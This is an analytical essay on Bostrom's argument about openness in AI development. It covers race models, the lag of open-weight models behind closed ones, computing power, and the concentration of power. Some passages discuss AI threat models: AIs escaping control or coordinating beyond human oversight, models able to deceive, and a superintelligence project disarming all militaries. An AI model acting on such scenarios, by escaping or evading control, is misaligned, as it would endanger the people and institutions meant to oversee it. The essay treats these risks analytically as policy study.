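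DeepSeek released R1's weights and much of its method. Fortune (2025) reported that within days Hugging Face had started a community project to reproduce the rest. DeepSeek had also shown that distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs, could pass R1's reasoning ability to a version of Llama small enough for far more people to run. For anyone who wanted to build on reasoning models, openness had cut the wait from months to days. An effect on the frontier is harder to see. Epoch AI describes the advance since September 2024 as linear, which suggests that progress did not jump after R1's release in January 2025. Progress might have slowed without R1, but nobody can observe that.

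Other evidence also suggests that AI secrets are hard to keep. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that news of improvements leaks quickly and that researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that trade-secret law can protect specific information but can't stop general know-how from spreading when researchers change jobs. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. However, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that treating algorithmic progress as common property is a simplification, because a leading company may keep some of its innovations to itself for longer.

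There is little sign so far of the crowding out that Saint-Paul described. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), open-weight models and the organisations that make them have multiplied faster than their closed counterparts since 2023, yet spending on computing at the frontier has risen sharply. It might have risen more without competition from free models, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes the effect of open weights on competition among model developers as uncertain. Direct studies of the economic benefits are also scarce, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues by analogy with open-source software, citing an estimate that such software contributes about 2.2 percent of GDP in the long run.

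Bostrom's premise looks about right for the small changes in openness he had in mind, but not for larger ones. If Google and others had published nothing for the past decade, AI would probably look very different.

### Whether faster AI is good

Bostrom thought faster AI was good on balance in the near term. He noted that self-driving vehicles could eventually cut road deaths from 1.2 million a year to a low level, and he cited a McKinsey forecast that AI-related technologies would be worth several trillion dollars a year by 2025. He also listed dangers, including autonomous weapons, surveillance and accidents in complex systems. A developer can keep the code for a weapon secret, but most basic research has too many uses for anyone to separate the good from the bad in advance.

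He treats AI's effect on jobs and inequality as a continuation of the automation under way since the Industrial Revolution, which brought hardship at first and enormous gains later. He argues that anyone who rejected near-term AI on these grounds would also have to reject perhaps most new technology. That argument was reasonable for the systems of 2016, but it gets weaker as AI approaches the cheap machines the policy paper imagines, which can do almost all human work. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, and few such jobs would be left.

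One long-term effect of superintelligence arriving sooner is that its benefits would arrive sooner too. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. At that rate, if openness brought superintelligence forward by six months, about 31 million people who would otherwise have died first would live to see it. How much they gained would depend on whether superintelligence cut death rates.

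If advanced AI arrives earlier, there is also less time to solve the control problem and to improve institutions and international coordination. Safety research is already fairly open, so extra openness would probably speed it up less than it would the rest of AI research. Bostrom adds in a footnote that safety research was probably growing faster than AI research as a whole. If so, a delay would let safety's share of the total effort rise, and that share has since risen at the leading conferences.

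The third effect is that superintelligence may arrive in time to help prevent a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This counts in favour of speed only if superintelligence reduces those dangers, which may depend on whether it leads to a singleton or a multipolar world.

On a person-affecting view, the first effect outweighs the other two, so speed looks good. On an impersonal view, the first effect hardly counts, and of the other two, one favours speed and the other favours delay. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises in his later paper, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that background risk were 0.1 percent a year, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than roughly 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows either number well,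 which is why Bostrom called the impersonal verdict uncertain.

He judged the overall effect of speed weak compared with the others he considered, because a bit more openness would change the arrival date only modestly. This argument is more convincing on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view, where he says even a modest change in the date could matter a great deal. In his conclusion he calls faster progress an especially important consideration for anyone who gives priority to people now alive.

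### Bostrom's later work on timing

The 2026 paper calculates the acceptable risk on the person-affecting view. Suppose people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97 percent. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

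This compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Take an initial risk of 20 percent:

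| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | None |
| 10 percent | About 8 months |
| 50 percent | About 2 years and 7 months |
| 90 percent | About 15 months |

When safety work is slow, waiting makes AI safer by too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough to finish it. The best launch date also differs between people, since someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to want an early launch than someone who is young and healthy.

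A fuller version of the model assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system, because they can then test the system itself. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does say that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire. In a preface to the forum version, he says he had also planned to cover the impersonal view but left it for future work that he admits he may never do. The omission matters because the impersonal view could reverse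 the paper's conclusion.

Bostrom has therefore changed his emphasis more than his view of speed. He already thought in 2016 that a person-affecting view favoured speed, and he remains as uncertain about the impersonal view in the 2026 paper. But he now places more value on a short pause near the end of development. A developer can pause without being overtaken only if it has a lead, and his main worry about openness in 2016 was that it would remove that lead. If the late pause is as valuable as he now thinks, openness close to superintelligence could be bad even from the standpoint of someone who cares only about people alive today.

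## How openness tightens the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom argues against sharing science and code mainly because he fears that openness would make the leading developer lose its lead. His argument depends on premises that can be tested against later models and recent AI releases.

### Why a small lead is dangerous

AI developers differ partly in what they know. One may have a better algorithm or a cheaper way to train models. Bostrom expects that if they all publish what they know, the differences that remain will be mainly in computing power and data. The leader's advantage then shrinks, and more developers can build something close to the best system.

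This matters if some safety work has to come late. A control method may depend on the system's details, so that engineers can't design or test all of it until everything else works. Bostrom gives the example of a method that then needs another six months of work. A leader nine months ahead could do that work and still finish first, but a leader two months ahead could do it only by letting a rival pass, and the rival might not do the work at all.

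More rivals also make it more likely that at least one is willing to launch without adequate safeguards. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each competitor independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is willing is then 27 percent with three competitors and 88 percent with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to wait.

Even a finished safety method can put a developer at a disadvantage if it makes the AI less effective. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a leader that used it may lose its lead. A leader with a large margin could use the slower system until researchers found a safety method that didn't slow the AI down. Bostrom adds that the leader might also use the time to bring about enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the faster, unsafe version.

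The argument depends on safety work coming late or putting developers at a disadvantage. If engineers could finish it years ahead, or if it made systems more useful, as training on human feedback did, a close race would do much less harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives some support to the idea that safety work comes late. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is two to four times as long as the delay in Bostrom's example.

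### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Bostrom had already helped to model this race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

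A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back only if

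(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can be no safer than that unless its lead is at least as large as the enmity, in which case it can be completely safe.

With full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.2. It prefers that 20 percent chance of success to letting the leader win, which gains it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by dropping all precautions and causing a certain disaster. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent, and it would rise to 85 percent if openness cut the lead to 0.15.

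At an enmity of 0.5, the same two leads give 40 and 70 percent. Halving the enmity exactly makes up for halving the lead, so a credible promise to share the benefits could offset some of the harm from a closer race.

More teams also raise the risk of disaster when everyone knows every team's capabilities. With full enmity and μ set to 1, the leader's average lead over the runner-up falls from one third with two teams to one sixth with five, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent.

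The percentages depend on the model's units and are not forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, that the team with the highest score always wins, and that each team makes a single choice. It also has no variable for openness. Bostrom cites the model when he predicts that openness would bring more developers near the frontier, but the number of teams is an input to the model, so it does not support that prediction. It does support the next step in his argument, that a smaller lead leaves less room for safety.

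### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could raise the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capabilities, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
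|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. If μ is only 0.1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by giving up a tenth of a unit of safety. In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. If teams do know their own skill, whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' skill too depends on μ and the enmity.

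When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the big risks, so the winner is likely to be reckless only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners on safety if it sees a rival close behind. This result is one reason Bostrom had mixed views on openness about capabilities. In a footnote, he cites the model as a case where such openness makes racing worse even if it reveals nothing that helps anyone build AI.

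Later work weakens that result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. In their model of two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(*mkᵢ*) / (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, e is the base of natural logarithms, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. With an advantage of 0.1 in *k*, a state wins 65 percent of the time if *m* is 6 and 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result for known capabilities becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

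When states learn about each other, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In their main numerical example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, and safer when it is below.

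They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviets had only 4 long-range missiles to their own 40. South Africa's secret nuclear programme is a counterexample, because rivals who didn't know about its progress did not race to match it. These cases show how openness or secrecy could affect a race, but four hand-picked examples (the others are the space race and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty) are weak evidence of their usual effect.

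*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) departs further from the original model by letting two firms adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, and two firms that are level can keep to the pace of safety research, because a firm that pulled ahead would also expose itself to the disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can occur.

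This challenges the claim that a tight race removes the option of pausing. Two equal rivals might both slow down out of self-interest, even though neither has a lead. But the model has only two firms, and both know how large the risk is. Bostrom worried about a much larger group, in which somebody might underestimate the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

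Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break away. This favours openness about capabilities, contrary to the 2013 result. The later models suggest that such openness is better than Bostrom thought in 2016, but they don't show that developers should share code, which could help rivals catch up.

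A wide lead can also be dangerous, because the laggard may risk deploying unsafe technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and the other models above deal mostly with the leader's position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize this work as finding that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

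There is some experimental support for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a game are very different from companies building AI, but the result suggests that protecting a careful leader's margin could make its rivals less careful. How much this matters depends on whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's safety choices affect the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes.

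### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence on how large a lead secrecy gives comes from comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI publishes a general index of capabilities and lists its findings on particular skills in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

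| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, for the model GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
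| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities, tested by the UK's AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Developers can tune a model for tests whose questions are public, intentionally or not, so the longer lag on private benchmarks is probably closer to the truth. The difference matters for Bostrom's example, because a closed leader that stopped for six months of control work would lose a four-month lead over open-weight developers before it finished, but would still have two months left of an eight-month lead.

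These figures also measure only how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level. When yaroslavvb took the June measurements, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag therefore doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach today's frontier. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months covers a larger difference in ability.

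Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, even though *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025. Open models can therefore come close to closed ones on benchmarks before customers find them comparably useful.

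The Chinese releases support Bostrom's prediction that openness puts near-frontier AI in more hands. They don't test his worst case, in which the leader publishes everything, because the current leaders keep their weights and most of their methods private. The followers publish theirs, which helps other followers catch up with them but doesn't reveal the leaders' secrets.

### Secrecy has not secured a lead

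The leading closed developers have an even smaller lead over each other than over open-weight developers. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on the general index, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. The estimates for the four companies overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

The order also changes quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February 2026, scored higher than every earlier model in Epoch AI's data. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored about one point higher, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer's unreleased models may give it a larger lead than these scores show, but its rivals have unreleased models too.

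American AI leaders increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow and that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Willison, who blogs about software and AI, reported that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter from July 2026. The signatories refer to intense competitive pressure and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. By September, executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

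Amodei's plan follows the same reasoning. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but limiting the speed of progress would require other companies to act too, and later other countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. So a leader can apparently make some sacrifices. He still considers a complete pause infeasible, and acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the rest of the field. These statements deserve some caution, since a coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies already in front, a criticism that Fudenberg and Koh mention.

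This weakens the case against openness in one respect. If closed developers are already too close together for any of them to stop for six months, publishing code can't take that option away. But full openness could tighten the race further. Developers that now need four months or more to match the leaders might need only weeks, and new ones could join without rediscovering what the leaders know.

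The reply is strongest for a pause that several companies agree on. Suppose the four leading American developers stopped for six months. They would no longer need a lead over one another, only over developers outside the agreement. At the current lag, the best open-weight developers would reach the old frontier in roughly four months if they kept up their pace. If the four had published everything, outsiders could start from the frontier on the first day. Passing the frontier may be harder than reaching it, though, because outsiders would have nobody left to copy, so a joint pause might be able to last longer than four months.

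Competitors can also learn from a closed model by training on its outputs. Some at OpenAI suspected this practice, known as distillation, in R1's case. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei considers distillation a way for China to extract capability from American models, and that Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. This is one company's allegation about a competitor. If the allegation is right, a developer that withholds its weights but sells access to its model still helps its rivals, and the small lag of open-weight models is partly a result of incomplete secrecy. The record is therefore weak evidence of how large a lead complete secrecy would give.

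### Whether computing power keeps the leaders apart

If computing power largely determines who is ahead, publishing algorithms would do little to help rivals catch up. Bostrom's argument allows for this, but the objection is serious because Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounts for most of the performance at the frontier.

Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that computing power is the most important ingredient in developing frontier models and that democracies have a substantial lead in it. According to The Decoder, the paper estimated that Huawei's total computing capacity would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions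 on its Chinese competitors, but its statements are not the only evidence that chips are important.

Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently took more than 80 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5 and scored 147. Epoch AI marks its computing estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but the differences are so large that they would remain even if the estimates were well off.

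According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes this to Chinese laboratories smuggling chips, renting American computing power through data centres abroad and copying American models by distillation. Improvements in shared methods probably explain part of it too. So a large advantage in computing power keeps the leader ahead at the frontier, but followers can reach the leader's earlier position much more cheaply than the leader did.

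An advantage in computing would also help a leader accept a slower but safer AI, because the leader could run more copies at once. Nvidia's estimated 25-fold advantage over Huawei would be too small to offset Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown. It would be enough to offset a safety method that made an AI five times slower, provided that more copies could make up for the lost speed.

How much of this advantage the leader keeps depends on what it publishes. Releasing algorithms and training code doesn't give rivals the computing power to use them, but releasing the weights gives rivals the trained model and leaves the leader with only its greater capacity to run that model and train the next one.

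## Who holds power when AI is open

A developer far enough ahead to have time for safety work may also be able to dominate everyone else. OpenAI's founders gave this danger as a reason for openness. In December 2015 Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because no small group could then hold overwhelming power. Bostrom quotes the remark in the openness paper as one of OpenAI's stated motives.

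In an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk imagined AI as an extension of each person, much as email and phone apps already are. According to Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), the founders discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and they decided in favor of many independent systems.

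OpenAI's founders argued that if everyone can use advanced AI, nobody can keep its benefits for themselves. They also argued that many AIs could contain one that malfunctions or is used by a criminal, which could be false even if the first claim is true. Sam Altman, who chaired OpenAI with Musk, compared this containment to the way good people, being the majority, hold bad people in check. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

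### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He starts with an imaginary history in which a group of rich and educated people in the 1920s fears that the first nation to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. The group's physicists discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but a badly built one destroys half the planet. The group sends instructions to every household, which prevents any country from monopolising the bomb, but within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

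Levy had asked whether openness would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought this was the wrong worry, because we would be luckier than we should expect if anyone could control the first superintelligence. He instead imagined two researchers. Dr. Good will test an AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only with an advantage, such as better colleagues or better ideas. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and launch the AI while Dr. Good is still testing. This is an early version of the argument about pausing that Bostrom set out a few months later.

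Alexander's reply explicitly assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and that there may be a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond that of humans in about a month. He supports the possibility of a hard takeoff by pointing to evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. The differences in intelligence that matter in practice may therefore lie within a narrow range, and engineers might cross it by running a larger version of a program they already have.

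Alexander agrees that openness makes sense if progress is gradual and control is easy. If a hard takeoff produces a controllable AI, he thinks Dr. Evil becomes a real threat and publication would help him. He says less about the case where progress is gradual but control is difficult, which probably best matches the years since he wrote. Rival developers have stayed within months of one another, so a careless release has not given anyone the sudden, permanent advantage he feared. That could change if AI takes over most AI research.

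Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral couldn't build one just by downloading the plans. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, described the same danger as Alexander in an email that Willison quotes, but the unscrupulous developer in Sutskever's version has an overwhelming amount of hardware. The need for hardware would limit the possible developers to rich companies and states, but it wouldn't make them any more careful.

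Alexander also doubted that monopoly was much of a danger. Microsoft once seemed likely to take over the internet but then lost ground to Apple and Google, software costs almost nothing to copy, and governments break up or regulate companies that become too powerful. AI would have to improve very suddenly for a company to overpower the US government before the government could react. He thought that even Google secretly taking over the world would be much better than extinction.

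He is right about that comparison, but he doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is. He also treats the government as a check on monopolies and never considers that it might hold one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes what the first project to build superintelligence might do after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army and disarm every other military without bloodshed. It could then choose whether to share power by releasing its models.

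### Capture by a small group and loss of a singleton

Bostrom largely accepts the claim about people. If many developers are close to one another in progress, one is less likely to become strong enough to monopolise advanced AI, and many people's preferences are more likely to shape the future. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on whose preferences would otherwise have prevailed.

But openness also makes a singleton less likely, even a democratic one, because many powerful parties are harder to bring under one decision-making agency than a few. Bostrom thinks this might be catastrophic.

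He worries that attack may prove easier than defence. Mature biotechnology might, for example, make it cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection remains prohibitively expensive. In a world of many independent powers, somebody would then probably release the microbe eventually, by accident, in a war, for blackmail or out of a wish to destroy the world. The same could happen with cyberweapons, drones or something only a superintelligent AI would think of.

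Suppose that ten powers each have a 0.1 percent chance of releasing the microbe in any given year. The chance that at least one does so within a century is 63 percent. With five powers, reaching the same figure takes two centuries. Having fewer powers only delays the danger, and to remove it they would need a way to enforce an agreement. In the policy paper, Bostrom and colleagues ask for the ability to stabilise the world in this way if it proves necessary, without assuming that it will.

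Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists and prominent critics of restrictions on AI, are more optimistic about defence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that free tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human can match. These tools became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they protect. Kapoor and Narayanan propose countering biological attacks at later steps in the attack, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology. They concede that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while and that AI might do so again, with schools, hospitals and power grids among the targets at risk.

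This is good evidence about software, which its owners can patch, but weaker evidence about Bostrom's microbe, because nobody can patch an ecosystem. His argument would also hold if attack kept its advantage in just one technology.

Bostrom also worries about digital minds, meaning software with a welfare of its own. Suppose a digital worker earns 5 dollars an hour and costs 1 dollar an hour in electricity and rented hardware. Its owner and every other owner can profit by running more copies. The extra labour pushes pay down until a copy working as hard as it can earns only the dollar it costs to run. This is a Malthusian outcome, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to use up any gain in income. A country that passed laws to protect digital workers might lose them to one that didn't, since software crosses borders more easily than people do. Bostrom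 concludes that preventing the Malthusian outcome may be impossible without global coordination.

That worry matters only if digital minds can be well or badly off. A singleton would make it possible to protect them, but it could also impose bad treatment everywhere.

Bostrom judged that the effects of a closer race on the political problem seemed negative on balance for reducing existential risk, but he doesn't explain how he weighed them. A permanent world tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe by his definition, and openness makes that less likely too. So his verdict seems to require that a singleton would probably be decent, or at least better than endless rivalry, and he gives little argument for this.

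He found a close race easier to defend on a person-affecting view. A future civilisation may have such vast resources that a tiny share would give one person nearly everything they could use. A guaranteed ten-billionth of the total might then be worth more than a 1 percent chance of owning it all. Self-interested people should therefore care much more about getting some share than about getting a large one, and a closer race makes it more likely that the benefits will be widely distributed.

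### Whether hardware or ideas are scarce

Openness also affects whether existing powers or newcomers gain more influence. If every developer has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Bostrom thought computing power was fairly widely distributed, easy to buy and to some extent possible for governments to control. Influence over advanced AI would then roughly follow existing wealth and political power. Algorithmic breakthroughs depend more on luck, and one company or a handful of people could make one and keep it secret. Openness might therefore appeal to someone who would rather leave AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary people than to whichever laboratory happens to succeed.

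If ideas are scarce, openness could have the opposite effect. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given one at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that a lone researcher has a particular idea within *y* years is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

and the chance of having all of them is *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers who share their ideas with each other, the chance of having a particular idea is

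*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to build the AI as the lone researcher. With a rate of 0.01, ten years of work and a group of ten, the chances are:

| Key ideas required | Lone researcher | Group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.91% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | 293 times |

The group benefits because its members can combine their ideas. If building AI requires only one idea, ten people working separately have the same 63 percent chance that at least one of them will succeed. If it requires three, their chance is less than 1 percent, because one person has to find all three.

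Secrecy favours large groups because each group must find every idea for itself. In an example with three ideas to find, one group of ten competes with a hundred people working alone. With complete secrecy, the group has a 25 percent chance of succeeding within ten years, 293 times a lone researcher's chance, and there is an 8 percent chance that any of the hundred will succeed in that time. If developers publish the first two ideas, the group's chance is only 6.6 times a lone researcher's, and the chance that one of the hundred finds the last idea before the group does is 100 in 110, or 91 percent.

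A tiny group could then take control of the future, but only if it also had the hardware. Bostrom is thinking of a *hardware overhang*, in which the world already has more than enough computing power for superintelligence and lacks only the final algorithm. Whether openness helps or hurts existing powers therefore depends on which input is scarce, and in 2016 he thought this was unclear.

Since then, computing power seems to have accounted for most of the performance of frontier models, so on Bostrom's reasoning openness should strengthen those who are already powerful. But computing power has turned out to be less widely distributed than he assumed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe the markets for computing and specialised hardware as highly concentrated and doubt that open models will change this. They estimate that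 training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about 6 million dollars at February 2024 cloud prices, far less than a frontier model but still too much for the lone inventor in Bostrom's footnote. Companies that succeed with algorithms can also raise money to buy chips, which blurs his contrast between lucky inventors and established powers.

Governments can also gain power from openness at the expense of AI companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's two open-weight models, released in August 2025, on isolated classified systems without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer effectively refuse a military or police use it objects to.

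### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

The founders' claim about machines is plausible at first. If no AI is far ahead, one that escapes control will face others of similar strength that people still control, so it may not be able to do much damage.

Bostrom doubts that this would work. The existence of many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in our interests. Early *Homo sapiens* also competed with one another, but this did little to help the other hominid species. AIs can also interact in ways that nobody intended, as trading algorithms did in the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices suddenly plunged. Those algorithms were very simple, whereas advanced AIs could plan and might coordinate by means that people can't use. Even if a balance of power restrained them, it might last only until one AI or coalition made a decisive technological breakthrough.

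Openness might also make the AIs too similar. If developers all start from the same published code, their systems may contain the same flaw and fail together. A single developer could instead build several equally strong AIs, but these might be even more alike, and the developer would have little reason to give any of them goals that differed from its own.

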